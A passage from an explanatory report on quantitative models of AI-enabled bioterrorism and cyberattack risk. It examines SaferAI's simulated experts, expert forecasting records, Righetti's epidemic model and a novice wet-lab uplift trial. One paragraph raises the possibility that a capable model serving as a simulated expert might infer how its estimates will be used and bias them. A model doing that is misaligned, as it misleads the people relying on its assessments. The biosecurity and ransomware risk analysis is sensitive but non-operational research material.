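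The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. This may be because the evidence points one way, or because a single model played all five personas, so they were not independent. SaferAI accepts that they may have been too similar. Their uncertainty ranges caused a separate problem. For some factors, the baseline had a long upper tail, and the simulated experts replaced it with a narrower, more symmetrical range. This lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same, and it is one reason why two of the scenarios showed AI reducing the risk.

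Sometimes they gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI. This looks like a mistake, because the prompt said that the more capable AI could also do all the easier tasks. But SaferAI's ranking of the tasks may instead be wrong, and human experts, who saw all five tasks together, may have raised their estimates each time to be consistent.

The main arguments for simulated experts are that they are cheaper and faster than human ones. Without them, SaferAI would have had one set of human estimates instead of nine scenarios. SaferAI also expects AI models to get better at forecasting, and argues that they need only match human forecasters to be useful, because they could then produce far more estimates for the same money.

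Quarks and colleagues at SaferAI ran four checks on the simulated experts, and Murray and colleagues summarise these checks in their general account of the method. The simulated experts could judge roughly how hard a task was from its description. Their estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task, and moved in sensible directions when the researchers changed the attacker's skill or the target's defences. The estimates also agreed closely with those of one of two groups of human experts. SaferAI describes them as consistent with those of its more conservative human experts, so the same tests could equally be read as showing disagreement with the less conservative ones.

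The simulated experts are coherent if they pass these checks, and Jackson and colleagues regard the results as promising, but they point out that nobody has shown the estimates to be accurate. The human answers can't serve as the standard while they differ so much from one another. Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, since an AI is being used to estimate the danger of AI of the same kind. A more capable model might infer how its answers will be used and bias them. Policymakers may also trust a panel of named people more than a panel of personas, even if both forecast equally well.

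### How good are the human judges?

Events have already tested some expert forecasts about AI, and several did badly. In July and August 2025, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop top-grade exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) within three months. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. (The body of the report puts each date a year later than its summary does.)

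Anthropic previewed its model Claude Mythos in April 2026. Mythos turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts on the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti now say both forecasts appear conservative. They find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would meet their definition, which assumed a model released without safeguards, but they do not say that AI has met it.

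Biologists similarly underestimated how fast AI would improve. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Asked when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments, most participants said after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached another capability that the survey asked about.

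Causal risk models mostly estimate what would follow if AI had a given capability, so a wrong date for its arrival does less harm than it might seem. Somebody could be bad at predicting when a capability will arrive but quite good at judging its consequences. Even so, experts who thought a capability was five years away when it was a few months away were probably picturing a weaker AI than the one attackers could soon use, and that could have affected their other answers.

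One trial did test the kind of judgement the models need, and the forecasters erred in the other direction. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete molecular biology laboratory tasks. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had AI models from mid-2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three of the main tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*).

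| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the novices' success, but the trial detected no statistically significant difference.

Parry and colleagues found the superforecasters the most accurate group and the virologists the least, although the samples were small and the differences between groups noisy. But a risk model multiplies by the uplift, so it depends more on the ratio between the two columns than on either one. The virologists were much too optimistic about novices, but their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, which is closer to what happened than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. These are ratios of group medians, and individual forecasters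 may have had other ratios in mind. This one trial is not enough evidence for a modeller to choose forecasters over specialists.

People in these surveys seem to have underestimated how soon AI would pass difficult tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work. Both errors can easily occur together, because two of these cases concern tests or technical tasks that the AI does by itself, and the other concerns a person doing physical work with an AI's advice. There is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. A modeller could also overcorrect. After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that novices with AI would succeed only 7% of the time in a repeat in 2026 and 11% of the time in 2030, which is very slow improvement given how many forecasts AI had just exceeded.

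Most of the forecasts behind the risk models will never be tested this way, because they concern attacks that have not happened and assume AI capabilities that may not arrive in the form described. Halstead and Righetti note that nobody can score such forecasts, so participants lack the feedback and incentive they would get in a tournament. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions with clear answers, and it is not yet known how much of that skill carries over.

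### Should every expert count equally?

SaferAI gives each expert the same weight. The usual argument for this is that errors in different directions tend to cancel, and Halstead and Righetti cite numerous studies in which a group's average or median was more accurate than its individual members. They also cite a recent finding that a small number of skilled traders account for most of the accuracy of prediction markets, which suggests that identifying skilled forecasters may be worth the effort.

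Roger Cooke's method, known as the classical model, does this by setting the experts an exam. Alongside the real questions, they answer some "seed" questions whose true answers the organisers know or soon will. For each one, an expert typically gives a median and a range meant to contain the truth 90% of the time. Over 20 seed questions the truth should fall outside the range about twice, and about half the answers should lie above the median. The calibration score measures how plausible the expert's actual record would be if their stated probabilities were right, so someone whose ranges miss eight times out of 20 scores close to zero. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The expert's weight is

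weight = calibration score × information score

and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight at all. Calibration scores vary much more between experts than information scores, so narrow ranges can't rescue a poorly calibrated expert.

The evidence for the method is favourable but mixed. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, calculated weights from most of the seed questions in each of 33 expert panels and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels on a measure combining calibration and information. The advantage came from narrower ranges. Equal weights did better on calibration alone, so a decision-maker who is mainly worried about overconfidence might reasonably prefer them.

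The choice of weights can matter a lot when a panel is small and divided. In the Cybench pilot, equal weights for the five remaining experts gave an estimate of 58% on the hardest task. The estimate would have been about 72% if seed questions had favoured group A, and 38% if they had favoured group B.

Good seed questions are hard to find, however, because they need known answers and should call on the same knowledge as the real questions, and there is hardly any record of AI-assisted attacks. The laboratory trial comes closest to providing them. Parry and colleagues scored their forecasters on 12 questions that the trial had answered. The best 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all the forecasters. That difference is small compared with the spread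 of opinion, since the middle half of all the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%. Also, someone who can predict how novices will do in a laboratory does not necessarily know how many people would want to start an epidemic.

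## How much would AI raise the risk of a bioterrorist epidemic?

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for GovAI, probably gives the most detailed public answer. It covers a single scenario, in which one person or a very small group makes a virus and releases it to start an epidemic. Righetti's median estimate of the chance of this happening in a given year is 0.15% without AI, and about 1% if AI becomes good enough at coaching people through the work.

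Righetti chose lone attackers because experts and moderately well-funded groups can plausibly do this already, so AI would make less difference to them. The model leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person, so its result covers only part of the biological risk.

### The six factors and the evidence for them

The model is a product of six factors:

deaths per year = people × share able to do the laboratory work × share who get past other obstacles × share who try that year × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

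Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else.

The evidence is best for the number of people. American universities award about 2,600 of the relevant doctorates a year. Righetti counts 16 years of graduates, assumes that 60% of them could pay for the equipment, and multiplies by 3.5 to extend the count from the United States to the world. This gives about 90,000 people, which Righetti raises to 150,000 after looking at private estimates. Similar calculations give 20 million science graduates and 200 million others.

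The second factor is the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory with nobody interfering. Righetti's interviewees disagreed strongly. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. An earlier panel of 12 experts had put the chance at 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled people. But these figures assume that the person keeps trying, and most people don't. From case studies of terrorist plots and a survey, Righetti estimates that the number still working halves each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, about a third would last three months and 8% a year. Righetti checked this against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. After allowing for people who give up, the survey implied success rates of about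 11% for the people with doctorates and 1% for the graduates. Righetti settled on 20% and 1%, with 90% ranges of 5–50% and 0.1–4%.

Nearly two-thirds of the graduates' successes in that survey came from people who put in at least a year. But very persistent people are so rare that an AI that helped only them would add little. To raise the overall success rate much, it would have to help people who would otherwise stop after three to six months.

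The third factor covers everything an attacker must do besides the laboratory work, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. Righetti had no direct data, so he looked at comparable undertakings. One database lists 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon, of which ten (21%) succeeded. Of 23 elaborate heists, 18 succeeded. Of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War, only two injured the target. Righetti estimates a success rate of about 20% for ordinary novices, then raises it because anyone who has managed the laboratory work is probably unusually capable. This is the right kind of adjustment because the factor should be conditional on success at the previous step.

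The adjusted value is less clear. The report's summary table gives 33% for people without doctorates, the table in the factor's own section gives 26%, and the text beside that table gives 50%. The summary table also labels the factor as the share who would be "caught or stopped", which must be wrong because the factor's own section defines it as a success rate and the multiplication uses it as one.

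The share of people who would try is the factor with the least evidence. Righetti counted about two cases in 30 years of science graduates who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could, or 0.01 attempts per million people per year. A comparison with plots against American presidents gave 0.1 per million. Righetti's report lists 32 plots per 400 million person-years, but that denominator looks much too small unless it covers only part of the population, because Americans have lived well over ten billion person-years since the war. Counting people with relevant extreme beliefs gave a lower bound that could be as low as 0.00002. Some surveyed experts gave answers as high as 100, but Righetti suspected they had misread the question. The final values are 0.3 per million for people with doctorates, 0.03 for graduates and 0.01 for others. For the first two groups, the top of the 90% range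 is a hundred times the bottom.

Righetti estimates the chance that a release causes an epidemic, defined as at least 10,000 deaths, by multiplying three rough probabilities: 40% that a suitable design is publicly known, 50% that the attacker picks it, and 80% that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which the report rounds to 20%. This estimate relies heavily on private conversations, and Righetti withholds some of the reasoning for security, so outsiders can't check it properly. The survey was little help because respondents split into two camps about whether a suitable design exists at all.

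Righetti bases the estimate of deaths per epidemic on the history of natural epidemics, using 2.5 million with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million. Historical averages depend heavily on a few enormous epidemics. Leaving out those that kill more than 100 million people cuts the average from 1–4.5 million to 0.4–1.1 million.

### Multiplying it out

The AI scenario has two conditions. First, in a randomised trial, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who complete the whole laboratory process within three months. Second, graduates using AI write attack plans that a panel of security specialists scores at seven out of nine on average. In a 2023 study, teams of three with only internet access averaged 3.5.

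Righetti then changes the factors to account for AI. The laboratory success rate rises from 1% to 11% for graduates, from 20% to 40% for people with doctorates, and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else. For the two less skilled groups, Righetti also doubles the share who would try, reasoning that more people will attempt something if they expect it to work.

| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others | Total |
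|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | |
| Get past other obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% | |
| **Baseline** | | | | |
| Able to do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | |
| Capable people | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 | 152,100 |
| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | |
| Capable attempts per year | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 | 0.0087 |
| **With AI** | | | | |
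| Able to do the laboratory work | 40% | 11% | 1% | |
| Capable people | 40,200 | 726,000 | 660,000 | 1,426,200 |
| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | |
| Capable attempts per year | 0.0121 | 0.0436 | 0.0132 | 0.0688 |

A capable person makes an attempt about once every 115 years at baseline and about once every 15 years with AI. One attempt in five causes an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.17% at baseline (0.0087 × 0.2) and 1.4% with AI.

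People with doctorates account for 70% of the baseline risk, though they make up less than 0.1% of the model's population. With AI, their share of the risk falls to under a fifth, and the graduates' share rises to nearly two-thirds. The graduates' contribution grows 22-fold because the trial result multiplies it by 11 and the assumption about willingness doubles it.

The share who get past other obstacles stays the same, even though one of the scenario's two conditions is that AI has become good at planning. Righetti assumes that two effects roughly cancel out: AI makes planning easier, but the people who now get through the laboratory work are less capable than those who could manage it unaided. This avoids the mistake, illustrated in the first section, of reusing a baseline probability. But it means that the planning condition has no effect on the result, and there is no evidence that the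 two effects are the same size.

### Why the published figures are lower

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations with a range for every factor and reports the medians:

| | Baseline (90% range) | With AI (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

Part of the gap between these figures and the hand calculation comes from the inconsistent third factor. Using 26% instead of 33% lowers the products to 0.16% and 1.1%.

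The rest arises because a median differs from a product of single values. For example, the share of people with doctorates who would try is 0.3 per million, with a range from 0.03 to 3. If the uncertainty follows a log-normal curve (a bell curve on a scale where equal steps multiply by equal amounts), half of the simulated values are below 0.3, but the average is about 0.8 because the high values are much further from 0.3 than the low ones. The average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages, but the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. Adding three groups together complicates the median further.

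Righetti's table also seems to mix medians and averages. The 0.3 is a median, but the 2.5 million deaths looks like an average. A log-normal distribution with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million has a median of 1 million and an average of 2.7 million. That is probably why the gap is larger for deaths. Multiplying by hand gives 4,300 deaths a year at baseline and 34,000 with AI, over twice the published medians.

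Righetti calls the published medians expected deaths, but an expected value is an average. Log-normal curves fitted to the published ranges give an average annual chance of an epidemic of roughly 0.35% without AI and 2.6% with it, and average annual deaths of roughly 8,000 and 58,000. These figures are crude, but someone who accepts Righetti's ranges and needs a single probability for next year should use one near the average. On that basis, AI would add about 50,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti's own figure for the increase is 12,000, which the report values at about $100 billion, using $8.75 million per life.

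In another scenario, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The median chance of an epidemic rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but median deaths reach 52,000 a year. This is mostly because Righetti now assumes 10 million deaths per epidemic instead of 2.5 million.

### What the reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti picked experts whose published work showed different viewpoints, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. Each reviewer was asked to spend about five hours on the review. They gave a range for every factor, saw the result the model calculated from their numbers, and then gave an overall judgement, which could differ from that result.

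The reviewers' median estimate of the annual risk was 0.1% at baseline (0.01–1%) and 0.6% with AI (0.1–3.3%). Their median estimate of deaths was 2,000 a year at baseline, the same as Righetti's, and 8,000 with AI.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasons before giving their own. For some factors, two reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap. The medians are also sometimes inconsistent with each other. Among the six experts, the median chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while median deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, even though nothing in the scenario makes the epidemics milder. This is probably because Righetti took the median of each answer separately, so different people supplied the middle values.

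The reviewers did agree about one input to the AI scenario, the number of capable people. The median expert thought that AI would raise it to 350,000, about a third of Righetti's 981,000.

### Asking for the risk directly

Williams and colleagues asked people to estimate the risk directly instead of calculating it from a chain of factors. Their 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had achieved a particular result by early 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute lists thirteen such assumptions.

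The median expert gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

| Estimate | Event | Starting estimate | If the condition is met | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone attacker causes 10,000 deaths or more | 0.15% | 1.05% | Ten points more graduates can do the laboratory work, and AI helps them write good plans |
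| Righetti's reviewers | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% | Same |
| Williams and colleagues' experts | Any human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | AI matches top virologists on a test |
| Williams and colleagues' experts | Same | 0.3% | 1.25% | Half of non-experts can do the laboratory work |

The difference in the number of deaths hardly affects the comparison, because about 95% of the epidemics in Righetti's model kill more than 100,000 people. The difference in cause matters more, because "human-caused" includes groups and states as well as lone attackers. In a later survey by the same institute, Parry and colleagues also counted laboratory accidents.

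The 0.3% that Williams and colleagues call a baseline is a forecast for 2028 that already reflects whatever the experts expected AI to be able to do by then, so it isn't the risk without AI. A single consistent forecaster who gave 0.3% overall and 1.5% on one condition must have thought the condition at most 20% likely, since a higher probability would by itself push the overall figure above 0.3%. This fits with the experts' belief that AI would not reach the virologists' level until after 2030.

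The conditional figures also aren't estimates of what the AI ability would cause. An expert told that AI will match top virologists by early 2026 learns that AI is advancing faster than expected in general, and may raise the risk for that reason too. This could explain an odd feature of the results. A high score on a test raised the median to 1.5%, while half of all non-experts being able to make a virus, which seems far more alarming, raised it only to 1.25%. (The difference may also be noise, since these are medians of 46 widely scattered answers.)

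The experts' estimates changed much less with laboratory skill than Righetti's model does. If 50% of graduates could do the laboratory work and the other factors in the AI scenario stayed the same, the hand calculation would give a risk of 4.5% a year. The experts may have thought that few people would want to carry out an attack however easy it became, or they may not have worked through the multiplication. Their answers don't show which explanation is right.

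### Has AI met the conditions?

AI met the test condition in April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 matched the top team of virologists. If the experts' forecasts are taken literally, the median expert should then have put the annual risk at 1.5%.

There are good reasons not to take it literally. In Parry and colleagues' survey some months later, the median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%. The respondents were a different group, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but they could have known about o3's score and evidently did not think it implied a fivefold increase. Also, o3 was one of the models novices used in the laboratory trial described in the previous section, and they did no better with it.

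That trial is the closest anyone has come to testing Righetti's laboratory condition (Righetti was one of the trial's two senior authors). The participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and four in five were undergraduates. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together serve as a proxy for making a virus. They had objectives but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

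Participants with AI could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. They did most of the work with models available in June 2025, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available six weeks into the eight-week trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

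Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The actual rates were so much lower that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Not finding a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

Other results point to a modest benefit. On the core task that most people completed, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger, 80% to 63%, and significant. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend.

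Hong and colleagues also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing that completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, though it seems a sensible way to handle so few successes.

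The same statistical model estimated that AI made participants 1.32 times as likely to complete all three core tasks, with an upper limit of 2.35. Since 6.6% succeeded without AI, that is a gain of about two percentage points, or about nine at the upper limit. The AI models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of Righetti's ten points, though only slightly at the upper limit. The trial did not test the planning condition.

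A 1.4-fold gain would change Righetti's result very little. If the graduates and others succeeded in the laboratory 1.4 times as often and nothing else changed, the annual chance of an epidemic in the hand calculation would rise from 0.17% to 0.20%. People with doctorates, who contribute most of the baseline risk, were not in the trial.

The trial was easier than Righetti's condition in some ways and harder in others. Participants received a working laboratory, and the researchers split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so completing the tasks doesn't show that someone could carry out the whole process. But participants had only 156 hours in total, about a month of full-time work, and could not study the subject or use AI for it between sessions. A determined attacker would have more time. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst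 case.

Learning that AI had helped so little lowered people's estimates of the risk only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered Parry and colleagues again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster put the risk at 0.7%. Righetti's model would produce a larger rise from that 20-point gain, so these forecasters too seem to treat laboratory skill as only one obstacle among several.

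### Newer AI models

The trial left open why AI helped so little, even though o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people get only from practice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to watch somebody do the work. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better answers from a chatbot won't remove it.

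Another explanation is that the advice was bad. Hong and colleagues found that the AI models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and that participants who used AI more did not do better on the task where this could be checked. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models of mid-2025 frequently gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 are more accurate. Part of what held the novices back is therefore probably less of a problem now. But accuracy doesn't measure how many more of them would have finished, because a novice also has to recognise good advice and carry it out.

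Some specialists think tacit knowledge was never much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that people working in biosecurity may rely too much on attackers' inexperience. The trial offers mixed evidence for this view. More than half of the novices managed one core task without AI, but very few managed all three.

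Developers have become less reassuring over the same period. Righetti quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Anthropic's tests, as described earlier, no longer give it strong evidence either way.

Some newer tests also examine whether an AI can do laboratory work itself. According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 includes an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own, using harmless organisms. Righetti's laboratory condition and the trial both concern how many people an AI can teach to do the work themselves. If AI and automated equipment took over part of that work, a trial of novices at the bench would underestimate the uplift, and the modeller would need a new estimate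 of the second factor for every group.

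## What do models of common cyberattacks find?

Criminals carry out thousands of cyberattacks a year, and some of these attacks leave records. Modellers can therefore start from past cases, which they can't do for bioterrorism. In December 2025 SaferAI published nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In seven, late-2025 AI raises expected annual damage above the baseline, and an AI that could solve every benchmark task in the study would raise it further. In the other two, late-2025 AI lowers the risk, which probably reflects a flaw in the estimates.

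| Attack | Attackers (RAND level) | Risk with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting invoice payments by phishing | One amateur (OC1) | Up, the largest rise |
| Stealing data and threatening to publish it | One to three people (OC2) | Up |
| Stealing passwords and selling them to other criminals | One to three people (OC2) | Up |
| Flooding a bank or shop's website until it fails | About ten professionals (OC3) | Up |
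| Ransomware against a small firm | About ten professionals (OC3) | Up |
| Ransomware against a large firm | About ten professionals (OC3) | Down |
| Cutting power at a regional utility | A leading cyber institution (OC4) | Up |
| Cutting power at a multi-state utility | A leading cyber institution (OC4) | Up |
| Stealing designs from a weapons maker | A top state unit (OC5) | Down |

All nine models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defences stay as they are. Adding up their estimates would not give the total risk from cybercrime, because SaferAI often had to narrow a scenario to make it possible to estimate.

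### Ransomware against small firms

SaferAI works through one model in full, in which attackers rent ransomware from a larger gang and target firms with 75 to 250 employees. They copy a victim's data and then encrypt it, so they can threaten both to publish the data and to withhold the decryption key.

The modellers estimated that the gangs have about 700 such customers, of which 200 are groups of about ten. They assumed that 40% of those groups pursue firms of this size, that 40% of these both copy and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups that do both get in by the one route the scenario covers. That leaves about ten groups, with a 90% range from one to 40.

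Three calculations put the number of attempts at 150, 350 and 400 per group per year. SaferAI chose 200, giving most weight to the 150, which is roughly what ten people could manage. The other two figures are based on a success rate of about 10%. But the model's success probabilities for the nine steps that can fail, from getting into the network to encrypting the files, multiply to only 6.4%. At that rate, the two calculations would give about 550 and 625 attempts, both above 500, the top of SaferAI's 90% range.

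A successful attack costs $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this, and the ransom for $165,000 (30% of victims pay, and they pay $550,000 on average). The recovery figure comes from a survey that asked firms about their most significant attack, so it may be too high for a typical one. The baseline is therefore

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $815,000 = $104 million a year

SaferAI gives $102 million, because it rounds the damage to $0.8 million.

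The modellers also checked the result against outside data. In the model, the ten groups collect about $21 million a year in ransoms. They have about 100 members, and SaferAI thinks roughly 3,000 people do this kind of work. If everyone earned the same, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. One industry estimate of actual payments in 2024 is $813 million. The match is reassuring given such rough inputs, but it tests only the ransoms, which make up a fifth of the modelled damage.

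The next table shows the baseline beside the values with AI. These come from SaferAI's simulated experts, not the human panel that also estimated this scenario. Each input is the most likely value (the peak) of a simulated distribution.

| Factor | Baseline | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
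| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| **Product** | **$104 million** | **$258 million** | **$590 million** |
| SaferAI's most likely total | | $103 million | $196 million |
| SaferAI's 90% range | | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

(The published ransom with AI, about $627,000, appears to be what a victim pays if it pays at all, so the damage row multiplies it by the chance of payment.)

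Calculated by hand, the damage is 2.5 times the baseline with the AI of late 2025 and 5.7 times the baseline with the strongest AI. SaferAI's published totals are much lower. Comparing its $103 million with the $102 million baseline would misleadingly suggest that AI makes no difference, because the baseline is a product of single best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution of totals.

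The simulated result peaks far below the figure obtained by multiplying the most likely values by hand, mainly because of the attack steps. For gaining administrator rights, the most likely probability of success with AI is 76%, but the 90% range runs from 18% to 95%. The distribution has a long tail on the low side, so most of its values are below 76%. Multiplying nine such peaks assumes a favourable probability at nearly every step, which few of the simulation's draws have. SaferAI shows the fair comparison, between the mean with AI and the mean without it, only in charts.

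A small part of the rise in the table is not due to AI. SaferAI did not ask for new estimates of steps with a baseline of 85% or more, but the published values for those steps still changed. For example, the value for exploring the network fell from 85% to 81%, and the value for copying the data out rose from 85% to 91%. Fitting curves to the baseline ranges probably caused these changes, which together raise the chance of success by about 5%.

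The simulated experts' reasons are often more informative than their numbers. They thought AI would help attackers get in and gain administrator rights, but would do little against a well-segmented network or offline backups. They also argued that whether a victim pays depends on its finances, insurance and policies. SaferAI's human panel, which expected a much larger increase in total risk, agreed with some of this. Several members doubted that AI would bring in many new groups, because newcomers need a reputation and sometimes a cash deposit before a gang will work with them. But the panel thought that an AI able to solve the hardest tasks could make it almost certain that attackers get in, while the simulated experts' most likely value for that probability was 77%.

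### Dividing the rise among the factors

SaferAI used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes, to find which factors contribute most to the increase. The modeller switches the factors from their baseline values to their AI values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the result, and repeats this for every possible order. A factor's Shapley value is the average change from switching it, across all orders.

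In dollars, the order matters. With the figures in the table, raising the chance of success adds $74 million if it switches first and $108 million if it switches last, because by then there are more attempts and each success does more damage. SaferAI avoids this by working with the logarithm of risk. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(risk) = log(groups) + log(attempts) + log(chance of success) + log(damage)

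Switching one factor from its baseline value B to its AI value U now changes the total by log U − log B, whatever the other factors are doing. Every order gives the same answer, so there is nothing left to average, and the Shapley value is simply

log(U / B)

To compare scenarios, SaferAI divides each value by the sum of all four, ignoring minus signs. It applies this to means. Applied to the peaks in the table, the method gives these shares for the AI of late 2025:

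| Factor | Gain (U / B) | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1.20 | 0.18 | 20% |
| Attempts per group | 1.08 | 0.07 | 8% |
| Chance of success | 1.71 | 0.54 | 59% |
| Damage per success | 1.12 | 0.12 | 13% |
| **All four** | **2.48** | **0.91** | **100%** |

For the AI that solves every task, the share due to the number of groups rises to 33% and the share due to the chance of success falls to 46%.

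The shares don't show the size of the rise, so an AI that raised harm by 2% could produce the same four percentages as one that raised it tenfold. Ignoring the minus signs causes another problem when factors move in opposite directions. If the number of attackers doubles and the damage per attack halves, the shares are 50% and −50% even though the risk hasn't changed.

### What the nine models have in common

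None of the four factors is the main cause of the rise in every model, and a factor that matters a great deal in one scenario can have a negligible or even negative effect in another. The number of attempts per attacker is never the most important factor. The simulated experts said this is because more attacks mean more chances of being caught, and attackers lack the infrastructure to run them.

In the data-theft scenario, AI from late 2025 considerably increases the number of attacks but not their chance of success, so firms would need to cope with more attacks of about the same quality. In most of the other scenarios, the chance of success rises too.

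The models also show no consistent relation between attackers' skill and how much they gain from AI. This is weak evidence that no such relation exists, because there is only one scenario for amateurs and one for top state units. The scenarios also differ in target and method, and nine models are too few to separate the effect of skill from the effects of those differences.

SaferAI designed two pairs of scenarios to test whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger targets. The ransomware pair shows no clear sign of this, since the number of groups attacking small firms grows while the number attacking large firms hardly changes. The results for power utilities are mixed, because a stronger AI increases the number of attackers targeting the large utility relative to the small one, but successful attacks grow by less on the large utility than on the small one.

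Risk does not always rise smoothly with capability. In the large-utility scenario, the simulated experts consistently wrote that the AI of late 2025 could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits. They wrote that an AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could, so the estimated chance of success rises once AI can provide that help.

### Why would AI make attackers less dangerous?

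Risk falls in two scenarios, espionage against a weapons maker and ransomware against a large firm. SaferAI suggests that two causes combined to lower the risk.

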